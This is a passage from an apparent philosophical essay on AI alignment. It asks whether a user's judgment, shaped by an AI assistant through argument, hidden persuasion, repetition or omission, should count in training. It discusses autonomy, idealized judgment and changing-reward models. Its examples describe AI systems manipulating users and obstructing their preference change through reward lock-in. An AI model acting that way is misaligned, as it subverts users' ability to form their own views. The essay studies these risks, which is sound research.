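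A proposal from the AI alignment literature is instead that a change of values is legitimate to the extent that the person directed it and could have slowed, stopped or redirected it. Three people who come to love jazz illustrate the idea. Daniel falls asleep at a concert, suspects that he is missing something, and listens carefully for weeks until he appreciates the music. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses drugs and coercive persuasion on its members. Finley has no view of jazz until a video site's recommender system supplies a stream of videos about it, and within weeks Finley is going to concerts.

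Daniel's change is legitimate and Elsa's is not, and we can see this without deciding whether loving jazz is good. Finley's case is in between. Finley never set out to appreciate jazz, the company had its own reasons for showing the videos, and such systems can encourage compulsive use, but what the cult did was far worse. One drawback of the criterion is that it would also forbid pressing a button that made everyone in the world peaceful.

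In the argument version, Ana can examine the reasons and walk away, as Daniel can. In the hidden-persuasion version, she couldn't redirect a campaign she didn't know about. In the repetition version, she is in roughly the same position as Finley. In the missing-option version, she asked the questions herself and could have asked someone else, but nothing prompted her to.

| Condition | Argument | Hidden persuasion | Repetition | Missing option |
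|---|---|---|---|---|
| She approves of holding the judgment | Met | Met | Met | Met |
| She approves, and nothing subverted her reflection | Met | Probably not met | Unclear | Unclear |
| She would not have resisted the process | Met | Probably not met | Unclear | Probably not met |
| The influence did not have to stay hidden | Met | Depends on what she read | Probably not met | Not met |
| She approves of both the judgment and its origin | Met | Probably not met | Depends on her answer | Depends on her answer |
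| She had adequate options | Met | Met | Met | Not met if the assistant was her main source |
| She could direct or stop the change | Met | Not met | Partly met | Partly met |

### When the influence also produces the approval

Several of these verdicts depend on what Ana approves of or would have resisted, and the assistant may have changed those attitudes too. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman raised this problem for Frankfurt and Dworkin with an example that Colburn discusses. A woman has learned from childhood to obey her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, but she wishes she didn't have such disobedient feelings. If autonomy means following the attitudes one approves of, she becomes more autonomous by suppressing her reluctance. Friedman thinks the opposite is more plausible, because the reluctance may be the one thing her upbringing failed to remove.

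An assistant could put Ana in a similar position. Months of its phrases about responsible recipients might change her view of the kidney rule and also lead her to admire people who hold others responsible. If she still feels some sympathy for a patient who drank, she may now regard it as a weakness. When a developer asks whether she endorses her new judgment, she will say yes because of the same phrases.

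Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that appealing to higher-order desires can never guarantee autonomy, because indoctrination may have produced those desires too. One could check whether Ana approves of her own approval, but that attitude would need checking too, and so on without end.

The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical* offers a reply to this regress: a person does not stop arbitrarily if she judges that further reflection would confirm her decision. That may make it reasonable for Ana to stop, but it doesn't help a developer much, because indoctrination can also make people certain. A committed member of Elsa's cult, for example, would expect further reflection to confirm her love of jazz. Consistency is no better a safeguard, since manipulators can give someone a coherent set of desires, or even a coherent life, as *Autonomy and Personal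 History* points out.

According to *Autonomy, Regress, and Manipulation*, Sarah Buss and Peter Railton have each claimed that the regress is a reason to stop understanding autonomy in terms of endorsement or deliberation. The article defends a theory based on deliberation.

Approval can have value even when someone else shaped the person who gives it, as with the praise of the music teacher's pupils. But it loses its value as a check on a judgment when the same influence produced both.

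An example with invented numbers shows how much weaker approval is as evidence when persuasion also shifts people's standards. Suppose 95% of people who changed their minds because of a good argument approve of the change on reflection. Of those who changed because of hidden persuasion, 20% approve if their standards stayed intact, and 80% approve if the persuasion shifted their standards too. A developer thinks Ana is equally likely to have changed her mind for either reason, and then learns that she approves of the change. If persuasion leaves people's standards intact, the probability that a good argument changed her mind rises from 50% to 83% (0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20)). If persuasion shifts their standards, it rises only to 54%.

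### Finding approval that the influence did not produce

Ana could state her terms before she uses the assistant, when it has had no chance to affect her standards. She might allow it to argue with her and show her evidence, and forbid it to flatter her or conceal who is paying for its advice. Advance consent can even cover hidden methods. Colburn mentions someone who fails to reshape his character by open means, then deliberately hands the task to an expert in covert persuasion. Christman likewise argues that for any process that supposedly destroys autonomy, one can imagine a person who autonomously wants her choices to come about that way.

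But approving a kind of influence in advance often doesn't settle whether a particular case qualifies. Ana allowed arguments, but whether a phrase like "patients who looked after themselves" is a short argument or a substitute for one is debatable. Her terms may also be too narrow. She might have forbidden emotional stories as manipulative, yet later learned from one what living with addiction is like. Daniel could at least suspect in advance that jazz had some value, but people often cannot anticipate what will change their minds. And someone who has used AI assistants since primary school may have no earlier standards that the assistants didn't influence.

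The historical condition doesn't require foresight, and a lack of resistance doesn't count if something inhibited reflection. Mele reports that Christman wanted to also require minimal rationality in the present, so Ana would have to be thinking clearly now. Neither safeguard specifies the point from which she is supposed to look at the process.

Suppose she starts at 4 on the ten-point scale for the kidney rule and would resist any attempt to move her more than one point at a time. An assistant moves her by half a point in each of eight conversations. If she inspects the process after each conversation, she sees only a small step from her current view and never resists, although she ends at 8. She would have resisted if she had seen the whole plan at the start. Judging the whole plan from her starting view detects gradual manipulation, but much education would also fail this test, because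 many students would have resisted if they had known at 18 what they would believe at 25.

Hyun uses history differently, counting values as authentic only if their causal history contains no coercion or manipulation. The person's own verdict then matters less. However, this account requires a prior definition of manipulation, and defining it as influence that undermines autonomy would make the account circular.

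Another possible test is to present Ana with the best case for her old view and see whether she keeps the new one. A developer can observe the result instead of guessing what she would have done. The test works best where the influence came from leaving things out. If the lists omitted a rule, she can now consider it, and if the deployer's assistant gave her only the facts on one side, she can hear the rest.

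This test works less well for repetition, which may have changed how much weight she gives to what she hears. If she is told that heavy drinking is an illness, she may now hear that as an excuse. The opposing case is also a new influence, so if she changes her mind back, she may only be following whoever spoke last. Varying the order of the arguments across a large group would show how common this is, but not whether it happened to her. Whoever selects the opposing arguments also has some control over the result, especially if the same assistant writes them.

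### Knowing about the influence and changing anyway

The philosopher Robert Young proposed that people display autonomy if, once they learn how a desire arose, they can either get free of it or identify with it. *Autonomy and Personal History* objects that conditioning can be strong enough to control what people identify with even after they learn about it. The experiments in which warnings about biased suggestions and flattery had no reliable effect give this objection some support, since those influences were far milder than brainwashing.

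Colburn considers what happens when the cinema audience learns about the frames. Some people might find other reasons for wanting ice cream, in which case the frames are no longer the whole explanation. Others might reject the desire but go on feeling it, like an unwanted craving. In practice, both outcomes can be hard to distinguish from a third, in which people make up reasons afterwards but the frames still explain the desire. People are often sincere when they rationalise, so asking Ana for her reasons won't always reveal which has happened.

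The other tests also give no single answer for users who know they are being influenced. A user who knows that an assistant is steering her and is content with this easily passes Frankfurt's condition. On Christman's, much depends on whether she tried to resist. Someone who read the warning and didn't mind the influence may pass, while someone who tried to discount the suggestions and failed does not, even though both could show the same change in an opinion survey. Control is similarly ambiguous, since a user can usually close the program, but closing it doesn't undo the effect it has already had.

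### Permissible change and the case of repetition

A developer also needs a category for changes that nobody has shown to be either acceptable or manipulative. Franklin and colleagues distinguish preference change, permissible preference change and outright manipulation. Preference change is the broadest category because they count automatic and unconscious likings as preferences. Almost anything a person does or sees might therefore change one. They do not formally define the other two categories, but discuss two kinds of attitude that help identify them.

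Meta-preferences concern which preferences a person wants to have, while preference-change preferences concern how she wants her preferences to form. A change can satisfy one and violate the other. Ana might be glad to become someone who takes responsibility seriously, but object to a sponsor secretly bringing this about. Franklin and colleagues cite the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's view that influence is manipulative if it does not engage people's capacity for reflective choice. They also warn that a weak meta-preference should not automatically override a strong ordinary preference. If Ana mildly dislikes learning from machines but cares a great deal about the kidney rule, her dislike is a poor reason to ignore what she thinks about the rule.

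The change in the argument version is permissible on any of these accounts. Hidden persuasion is manipulation at least where it depends on secrecy, which helps answer whether counting Ana's judgment gives the deployer an extra vote. Until she learns of the instruction, a developer has good reason not to treat the judgment as her own. If she learns of it, hears what the assistant withheld and keeps her view for reasons she can defend, there is a much better case for treating the judgment as hers. The missing option can be remedied similarly, by showing her the rule.

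People can disagree about whether a judgment produced by repetition is autonomous even when they know all the facts. Ana had adequate options, could have stopped using the assistant, and approves of her view, but the only reasons she can offer are the phrases the assistant repeated. Anyone who thinks autonomy requires reasons that survive disclosure will say the judgment isn't hers yet. But critics of reflective accounts object that such accounts make the autonomous person a detached calculator, and Colburn himself accepts commitments that people have never examined. Knowing whether someone chose the phrases to change Ana's mind would show whether there was a plan to manipulate her, but she would have had no more control over their effect if they had emerged from training. Her earlier view may also have come from repetition. If she grew up hearing that drink is an illness and never thought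 about why, a developer who discounts her new judgment for that reason has the same reason to discount the old one.

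## Tests based on idealized judgment

A test based on idealized judgment defers to what a person would judge under better conditions, such as full information and careful reflection. It gives less weight to how she came to hold her present view. If repeated phrases shaped Ana's new judgment and her upbringing shaped the old one, a developer could set both aside and try to work out what she would think if she knew the facts about transplants and alcohol and had time to consider them.

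People often make small corrections of this kind for each other. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly believes the diamond is in it. A friend who knows that the diamond is in box B doesn't help Fred much by handing him box A. Correcting this one belief leaves Fred otherwise unchanged. Moral judgments usually depend on more than one belief, so philosophers have proposed larger corrections, and they disagree about which parts of a person to leave alone.

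### What to correct and what to keep

The mildest correction only selects among judgments that a person already makes. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), the political philosopher John Rawls sets aside judgments that someone makes hesitantly, while upset or frightened, or when she stands to gain from the answer. He calls the rest considered judgments and keeps them as the best guide to her sense of justice. He then compares them with general principles and revises whichever seems less secure until the two agree, a state he calls reflective equilibrium.

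Ana's judgment would probably pass Rawls's filter in all four versions of her case. She is calm and confident, and she doesn't need a kidney. Months of repetition may even have removed the hesitation that would have led Rawls to set her view aside.

The philosopher Richard Brandt wanted to correct desires as well as select among them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), he imagines a person who repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at the right moments. Someone who has feared dogs since one bit him might lose the fear by often recalling how rarely dogs bite. Brandt called this process cognitive psychotherapy, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. He ruled out evaluative language and anyone's prestige as means of persuasion, so an assistant that talks about "responsible recipients" could not conduct the therapy.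 But this rule covers only the therapy. If the assistant's phrases have already changed what Ana wants, Brandt would still count her new desire as rational if it would survive the therapy.

Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, explains that Peter Railton identifies a person's good with what he would want himself to want if he looked at his actual situation with full and vivid information and made no errors of reasoning. The account uses "want himself to want" because better-informed people acquire new tastes. If a labourer with little schooling would love proving theorems had he studied mathematics, that doesn't make a hard theorem good for him today. Railton therefore uses as an adviser the labourer with his knowledge and reasoning corrected, who advises him about his actual circumstances.

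Michael Smith's account of reasons for action also appeals to what an idealized version of a person would advise, rather than what that version would do. In his example, a squash player has lost and is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he went over to shake hands. A perfectly rational version of the player would shake hands, but would advise the angry player to leave the court. Smith also requires the adviser's desires to form a coherent whole, so the adviser may care about different things from the person being advised. He expects fully rational people to converge on the same desires.

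Yudkowsky went furthest, suggesting that a very powerful AI should act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wish they were, and had developed further together. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred but says he is protecting others. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to outgrow his own. With less hatred he would be horrified by his plan, so Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition. The extrapolation changes Fred's knowledge, his speed of thought and some of his character, but keeps his hopes about what kind of person to be.

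Under Yudkowsky's proposal, the AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes agree. A strong and settled preference among 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak and confused one among 60%, so agreement isn't decided by majority vote.

### What is good for someone and what is fair

Railton's account defines what is good for a person, while Rawls's considered judgments are about justice. Brandt used rational desires to define both a person's good and right action. He defined right action through the moral code that fully rational people would support for a society in which they expected to live. Yudkowsky treats a person's moral thinking as one of many things the extrapolation would develop.

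The difference matters because a well-informed person can still be selfish. Suppose the former drinker who needs a kidney learns everything relevant about transplants. He will probably still want the hospital to reject the rule. That preference shows what is good for him, but not whether the rule is fair. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give an example from AI training. If a developer asks users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, most may say yes, but their answers don't settle whether the model should generate them.

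A developer who idealizes Ana's moral judgment therefore has to estimate what she would think fair, which may differ from what she would want for herself. In ideal observer theories, the judge is impartial as well as informed, but requiring impartiality brings a moral assumption into the procedure. Shemmer finds a similar circularity in accounts of well-being. Railton's adviser needs some goodwill towards the person he advises, since otherwise he might want her to work hard for his own amusement. Yet if we stipulate that he is benevolent, we define her good in terms of someone who aims at her good. Likewise, requiring an idealized Ana to be fair presupposes some view of fairness, and people who disagree about the kidney rule may disagree about that too.

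### Whether anyone could know enough

Full information includes knowing what different lives are like. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, describes the ideal as a bird's-eye view that takes in every point of view a person might have in the lives open to her, and doubts that anyone could occupy it. Norlin (1995) explains the difficulty in a review of her article. Someone can try both licorice and peach ice cream and remain the same person, but choosing between a life of sympathy and a life of indifference to others means choosing which sensibilities to develop. Fully appreciating either life seems to require already having the sensibilities that go with it. An adviser who could appreciate both might have no settled character from which to prefer one.

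The philosopher David Sobel raised a related problem about experiences that depend on earlier ones. As he recalls in *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009), someone who has had many kisses can't experience another as a first kiss, so no one could sample all her possible first kisses and compare them.

Idealizing a judgment about fairness may require even more experience, because such a judgment concerns other people's lives. Ana would need to understand what it is like to depend on alcohol and to watch a sister die on a waiting list. Each experience might change how she sees the other, and the order in which she had them might affect her conclusion.

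Norlin replies that these objections apply only to accounts that demand all the information. One could instead ask what a person would want if she knew everything she is capable of knowing. He notes that Rosati herself refers to ordinary good conditions, in which a person is free of emotional distress and aware of the information available. A developer could approximate these conditions with real people, for example by letting Ana talk with transplant doctors and former patients. Ana would still not know everything, but jurors also decide cases without having lived the lives of the people involved.

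Rosati also objects that a person may not care what her better-informed self wants. In Norlin's comparison, someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of her is obsessed with it. According to Shemmer, Rosati accepts that the ideal self can have authority if it addresses the concerns that led the person to seek a better-informed view. Ana might well care what she would think if she knew more about alcohol, since that could reveal a mistake by her own standards.

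The objection is stronger where information permits more than one conclusion. Shemmer imagines a fully informed self who converts to a religion. Because the facts allow the conversion but don't require it, the actual person can reasonably decline to follow. Shemmer therefore proposes that the ideal self should give only advice that someone could, in principle, justify to the actual person or to someone she has good reason to trust. A developer who told Ana that a better-informed version of her accepts the kidney rule, but had no idea why, would fall far short of this requirement.

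### Why idealize at all

Even if idealization is possible, it needs a justification. Sobel describes the philosopher David Enoch's challenge to theories on which a person's own attitudes make something good for her. Enoch compares idealization to repairing a watch. Replacing the battery makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a working watch is more likely to show it correctly. If the watch's reading determined the time, a low battery couldn't make it wrong. Similarly, if people's attitudes determine what is good for them, it is unclear why anyone should improve those attitudes before consulting them.

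Sobel replies that information makes a desire fit its object better. In a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best, she might clean her palate between flavours and try them in different orders. These precautions help her taste each flavour accurately, without assuming that any of them is the right one to like. Similarly, a person who wants something because she misunderstands it doesn't, in a sense, want the thing as it really is. Enoch rejects this reply in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

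Sobel's reply also works better for some idealizations than others. *On the limits of idealized values* lists many possible improvements, including vivid imagination, greater intelligence and empathy, consistency, and negotiation between representatives of different perspectives. Vivid imagination can give someone a more accurate picture of an option. Greater empathy might too, but it might also change what she cares about, and Sobel's reply doesn't justify that change.

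For a developer, the answer depends on why Ana's judgment counts. If the developer treats it as evidence about what is fair, Enoch's watch is a good model, because there is a right answer and Ana is more likely to reach it when she knows more. But if her judgment counts because she is entitled to a say, idealizing it needs more defence, since election officials count the votes people cast, not the ones they would have cast after more study.

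Sobel's argument justifies some correction even here. Suppose Ana accepts the kidney rule because she thinks it applies only to patients who refused treatment for their drinking. She has accepted a rule no one proposed, and telling her the real rule lets her have a say about it. But the opinion of a cleverer, more patient and more compassionate Ana is much harder to count as her vote.

### Ana from two starting points

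AI influence adds a problem that these debates leave open. Idealization has to start from someone's actual views, and Ana has held two. A developer can test whether the starting point matters by idealizing her once from her earlier view and once from her later one, with the same information and care each time. It matters only if the resulting judgments differ, and in that case idealization alone doesn't determine which one to accept.

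Suppose, using invented numbers, that Ana rates the kidney rule from 0 (unacceptable) to 10 (fully acceptable). She starts at 5, adds points because some patients could have avoided needing a kidney, and subtracts points because heavy drinking can be an illness. For each consideration, *a* is how far she thinks it applies to patients who drank, from 0 to 1, and *w* is how much weight she gives it:

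judgment = 5 + a(avoidable) × w(avoidable) − a(illness) × w(illness)

At first, she thinks avoidability applies to degree 0.4 and illness to degree 0.8, and gives each a weight of 5, so her judgment is 5 + 2 − 4 = 3.

In the argument version, the assistant leads her to think that avoidability applies fully (1.0) and illness somewhat less than she had thought (0.6). Her weights stay at 5, and her judgment rises to 5 + 5 − 3 = 7. In the repetition version, she learns nothing about patients, so the two values of *a* stay the same. But the phrases raise her weight for avoidability to 9 and lower her weight for illness to 2. Her judgment again rises to 5 + 3.6 − 1.6 = 7.

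Now suppose that full information would lead anyone to think that each consideration applies to degree 0.5.

| Version | Starting point | Weights (avoidable, illness) | Judgment at the start | Judgment with full information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument | Earlier view | 5, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Argument | Later view | 5, 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Repetition | Earlier view | 5, 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Repetition | Later view | 9, 2 | 7 | 8.5 |

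In the argument version, Ana reaches 5 whether she starts from her earlier view or her later one. The assistant had convinced her of something partly mistaken, her earlier view was partly mistaken too, and the same facts correct both. In the repetition version, the facts move her from 3 to 5 if she starts from her earlier view, and from 7 to 8.5 if she starts from her later one. The facts correct her mistakes about patients, but they don't determine how much responsibility matters compared with illness, and the repetition changed her view of that. The missing-option version should turn out more like the argument version, because information can restore the rule that the lists left out.

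Real cases are less clear-cut than the numerical example. A moral argument can change what someone thinks is important as well as what she believes. Careful reflection should expose the earlier Ana to the argument and the later Ana to the objections. The two may then agree, but they could also disagree if people tend to favour the side they heard first. The effects of repetition might not survive reflection. If Ana kept vividly in mind what alcohol dependence does to people, as in Brandt's therapy, she might again give illness as much weight as she once did. Only evidence about how people respond to such reflection could show how often this would happen.

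A more ambitious idealization doesn't necessarily bring the two Anas closer. Suppose Ana once wished she were more compassionate, and the phrases have made her wish she were stricter. If we imagine each Ana as more like the person she wishes to be, the gap between them grows. Yudkowsky likewise says that taking account of a person's wish to be better can increase or reduce "spread", his term for unpredictability in the outcome of an extrapolation.

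If Smith is right that fully rational people would converge, the two Anas would eventually agree however far apart they started. On a related question, Yudkowsky is unsure whether different reasonable definitions of volition would each lead to a different final definition that endorses itself, or all lead to roughly the same one. The outcome could therefore depend on the choice of definition as well as the choice of starting point.

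Yudkowsky also thinks that when people's extrapolated wishes remain unclear, a system should leave the matter open and call a programmer, or shut down safely, rather than guess. He thinks it should take less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Ana's case, this would mean looking for what both idealized versions agree on. They might agree, for example, that a hospital shouldn't refuse a patient who has been sober for ten years, but disagree about one who stopped drinking last month. The developer could train the model to rely on the first judgment and to present the second as disputed.

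Agreement from both starting points shows that the assistant's influence would make no difference in the end, but the judgment could still be wrong. The earlier and later Ana had the same parents and read the same newspapers, which could have led both to the same mistake.

### When an AI system estimates the ideal judgment

Nobody can observe what a fully informed Ana would judge, so a developer has to estimate it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider using AI to do this. A system could aim at what a person would prefer if she had accurate beliefs. It might also infer what people would come to want if they thought harder, if it combined a model of them as limited reasoners with formal theories of moral reasoning. Such theories can derive further conclusions from an initial set of human judgments. These judgments may support several conflicting sets of conclusions, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues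 suggest keeping all of them to avoid dogmatism.

They regard informed preferences as only a partial solution. The approach suits changes that come from learning or reasoning, because the later preference is better informed than the earlier one. It doesn't help when preferences drift, when they adapt to an oppressive or addictive environment, or when someone deliberately changes her values, because neither preference is then more informed or rational than the other. It doesn't help with the repetition version of Ana's case for the same reason.

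Using AI can also make these tests circular in practice, because the system that estimates Ana's ideal judgment, or chooses the information for it, may be the one that influenced her or one that learned from similar judgments. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later summary of Yudkowsky's proposal, describes people as they would be if they knew everything the AI knew. If the AI has a slanted picture of alcohol dependence, these idealized people would share it. Even an accurate system has to choose which facts to present, because no one can consider them all. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that preferences cannot settle what counts as full information, so someone has to make that judgment on other grounds.

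A biased estimator can also make the two starting points appear to agree. Suppose the assistant's own answers on the kidney rule correspond to an 8, and each of its estimates lies 30% of the way from the true ideal judgment to that 8. In the repetition version, the true ideal judgments are 5 and 8.5. The assistant estimates them as 5.9 and 8.35, so the gap shrinks from 3.5 to 2.45. If the assistant attributed its own view to everyone, both estimates would be 8 and the gap would disappear. The developer might then wrongly conclude that the influence had made no difference.

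Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, discusses a personalized adviser that would learn about its user from interviews, questionnaires and perhaps her online behaviour. It would build one model of her as she is and another of the person she hopes to become, and give advice meant to narrow the gap. Lang notes that the user's hopes may be vague or contradictory and may change over time. The adviser then has to decide whether to keep the values she started with or follow the ones she has now, which he calls the Anchoring Problem. This is close to the choice between Ana's two starting points.

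Lang proposes that the adviser reason with the user instead of deciding for her. If her stated values, hopes and behaviour conflict, the adviser should point this out and ask whether she has changed her mind or is finding her ideals hard to live up to. Lang thinks the user's participation would help protect her from an adviser that takes over her values. It would probably also catch some errors that the adviser would miss if it estimated her values without asking her. But the adviser still chooses which conflicts to raise and how to describe them, so it could also influence her through the conversation.

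Edelman and colleagues propose changing how systems represent values. Their "thick models of value" would include some of people's reasons and the relations between their values, which would help show whether someone reconsidered what matters or gave in to outside pressure. For example, if someone asks for health advice, the system might find out that she wants vitality and joy more than the longest possible life. With such a record, a developer could at least see that Ana defends the kidney rule only with the assistant's phrases. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

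Estimates of a person's ideal judgment are difficult to test because the true ideal judgment is hard to find. Lang cites an experiment with a chatbot that imitated the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which readers of his work could not reliably tell its answers from his. The experiment shows how well a model can imitate a person who left a large body of writing, but not that it can predict what someone would think after learning facts she has never considered. Most people also leave far less writing to learn from.

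Developers could test modest estimates directly. A model could predict what Ana and others will judge after a weekend meeting with transplant doctors, former patients and critics of the rule, and the developer could then hold the meeting and compare the predictions with the participants' actual judgments. Accurate predictions would be some reason to trust the model on similar questions, but much weaker support for claims about what people would think after years of study or with different characters.

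Yudkowsky measures this difference as "distance". An extrapolation is short if the person would readily agree once someone explained it, medium if she would need a long education first, and long if she would find it incomprehensible. He thinks that in everyday life people should make only short extrapolations on a friend's behalf, and should accept the friend's disagreement if she still disagrees after hearing the argument.

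Persuasive AI, like the models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested, makes this measure less reliable. If an assistant explains to Ana why her ideal self would accept the kidney rule and she agrees, the assistant may have estimated her ideal self's judgment correctly or may just have persuaded her again. The developer would learn more from her refusal than from her agreement, especially if the assistant had tried hard to convince her. Someone without a stake in the estimate could explain it to her instead, along with the best case against it.

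## Whether to defer to judgments before influence, after it, or without it

A developer who can't reliably estimate what an ideal Ana would think could instead defer to the view she held before she used the assistant, the view she holds now, or the view she would hold now if the assistant had never affected her. The third might differ from both of the others, because her friends and her reading would still have influenced her. The view the developer chooses is the baseline. Training rewards whatever scores well by that baseline, which in some cases includes changing Ana.

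### A model of changing preferences

Reinforcement learning usually represents a task as a Markov decision process, or MDP. At each step, the system observes the state of the world and takes an action, and a fixed reward function scores the result. Training looks for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that earns the highest expected total. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, extend this model to people whose preferences change and whom the system can influence. Their dynamic reward MDP, or DR-MDP, has five parts:

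- S is the set of possible states of the world outside the person.
- Θ (theta) is the set of cognitive states the person could be in. A single cognitive state, θ, covers everything that affects how she evaluates an action, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- A is the set of actions the system can take.
- T gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state, given the current ones and the system's action.
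- R_θ is a reward function, and there is one for each cognitive state. It scores a step as the person would score it if she were in that state.

The system influences a person when its actions make her cognitive state develop differently than it would have if the system had done nothing. In an ordinary MDP, the reward function determines the best policy, but in a DR-MDP two versions of the same person can score the same step differently, so someone must first decide whose scores to add up.

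Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with Bob, who dislikes conspiracy theories. At each step, a system can show him some or leave him alone. If it shows him some, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step and wants more. If it leaves him alone, he has his natural views at the next step. An appendix gives these payoffs for a mathematically identical example:

| | Leave Bob alone | Show conspiracy theories |
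|---|---|---|
| Score from natural Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Score from influenced Bob | −100 | 100 |

Suppose Bob starts with his natural views and the system runs for three steps. The number of steps is called the horizon, H. Writing θ₀ for Bob's cognitive state at the start, θₜ for his state at step t and θ_H for his state at the end, the totals are:

| Who scores each step | Always show | Never show |
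|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was at the start (θ₀) | −300 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at that step (θₜ) | 100 | 30 |
| Bob as he is at the end (θ_H) | 300 | 30 |
| Bob as he would have been without the system | −300 | 30 |

In the second row, natural Bob rates the first step −100, and influenced Bob rates the other two 100 each. Over two steps, the total would be 0 for showing him the theories and 20 for leaving him alone, so showing him the theories gives the higher total only from the third step.

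Most people would probably side with natural Bob. Carroll and colleagues use the same payoffs for Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or leave her alone. Tired Diana values a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised, she values a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100. If the system should leave Bob alone but nudge Diana, no rule based only on the payoffs can get both cases right.

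Carroll and colleagues leave open whether nudging Diana is right, since she may have good reason to want some peace. They also acknowledge that a fuller description of the two cases might include what makes them different, but they doubt that developers could collect all of that information in practice. The four versions of Ana's case raise the same difficulty. They all leave the same entry in the dataset, so a developer can't choose between her earlier and later views by examining the scores more closely.

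### Judgments before influence

Deferring to the earlier judgment avoids the circularity that Elster found in the fox's case, because what Ana thought before she used the assistant can't be an effect of it. Keeping a fixed record of that judgment also seems to remove any reward for changing her mind, because her new opinion will never count.

People sometimes want their earlier judgment to bind them. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she asks it to forget this and order fast food. Her first request was about exactly this situation, so it has a claim to deference that an ordinary earlier opinion lacks. Ana first thought the rule about kidneys was unjust, but she never asked anyone to hold her to that opinion.

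If she then changed her mind because of a good argument, a developer who defers to her first view ignores what she learned. Carroll and colleagues describe a similar problem with a therapy chatbot. A developer fits a reward function to the preferences of a new user, Charlie, who at first approves of some unhealthy habits of thought. A chatbot trained on this reward over long conversations would probably encourage those habits, even if Charlie would otherwise have come to question them.

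The same baseline can lead a system to resist change. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. The best policy by those initial preferences is to keep showing him conspiracy theories. If he recovers his natural views, the best policy is to turn him back into a conspiracy theorist, even though he now objects. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining may not end it, because the system will have kept Bob's preferences the same when the developer asks him again. This lock-in comes from a training objective that rewards the system for stopping Bob from changing, unlike the lock-in that Qiu and colleagues modelled.

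Carroll and colleagues also describe how this could happen in a cooking game. A player enjoys delivering finished soups and has no interest in putting onions into pots, but in the model, doing a task makes her like it more. At one point, she could easily raise the team's score by picking up an onion on her way across the kitchen. A robot trained on her initial preferences would have a reason to block her, because after delivering one onion she would like both tasks equally and would play differently from then on.

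One argument in the AI alignment literature is that this kind of obstruction is a harm in itself. People have an interest in shaping their own values, and a society that arbitrarily kept its members from taking up new pursuits would limit their freedom even if they were content. John Stuart Mill's defence of liberty supports the same conclusion. People have often been wrong about what matters, so they have reason to protect their ability to change their minds.

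A system with fixed criteria can hinder change without forbidding it, because the criteria also affect what people notice. If a firm uses software to screen applicants by its current criteria, its managers may never meet the applicant who would have shown them that the criteria were too narrow. Similarly, an assistant trained on Ana's first view might always discuss kidney allocation in terms of illness. She would then never hear the argument about avoidable need, and her old judgment would depend on a missing option, as her new one did in the earlier version of her case.

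Deferring to the earlier judgment can still reward influence. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an AI assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he finds that he hates it. If the assistant is scored by his initial preferences, its best policy is to push him into poetry and keep him there, although the later Derek scores every step −10. The assistant has no incentive to change his preferences, but living as a poet changes them. Carroll and colleagues show that the harm can be arbitrarily large by the later person's standards.

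In Parfit's discussion, the young man wanted to be a poet whether or not he would go on wanting it. Parfit asked whether such a wish still gives a person any reason to act once he no longer has it. Many people would say it doesn't, and that the older man may do something else with his life.

Moral judgments are usually unconditional in the same way, but this gives us little reason to favor the earlier judgment. When Ana first thought the kidney rule unjust, she thought it would be unjust even if someone later talked her out of it. After changing her mind, she thinks the rule was acceptable even when she opposed it. Each judgment applies to the time when she held the other, so the earlier one gains no priority from having come first.

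### Judgments after influence

One clear reason to defer to the later Ana is that she may know more. She remembers why she held her first view and has since heard other considerations. Deferring to her also seems more respectful, since she is the one the developer can consult and who will complain if ignored.

Carroll and colleagues cite a related test for nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. The philosopher L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein propose that a nudge is legitimate if the person later judges that it made her better off. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that this test can mislead when the nudge manipulated her into approving. He suggests requiring that she judge the nudge beneficial both before and after it.

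Later approval can mislead even without manipulation. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman examined reasoning in which someone decides to do something because she will be glad she did it. Parents who love their child may reasonably be glad of the decisions that led to the child's birth, but it doesn't follow that each decision was wise when they made it. Likewise, Ana could be glad of her conversations with the assistant because they made her interested in medical ethics, even if they also left her with a worse judgment about the kidney rule.

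Experiences that change what a person cares about, which Paul calls transformative, raise a further difficulty. Someone deciding whether to have a child may be unable to know beforehand what it will be like or how it will change her values. As Carroll and colleagues summarize her argument, Paul holds that decisions that change the self have no rational basis. The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit had similarly observed that such a decision changes the basis on which a person would assess it. One conversation about transplants is unlikely to be transformative, but years of relying on an assistant for advice might be. If so, neither the person's earlier self nor their later self would be a neutral judge of the change.

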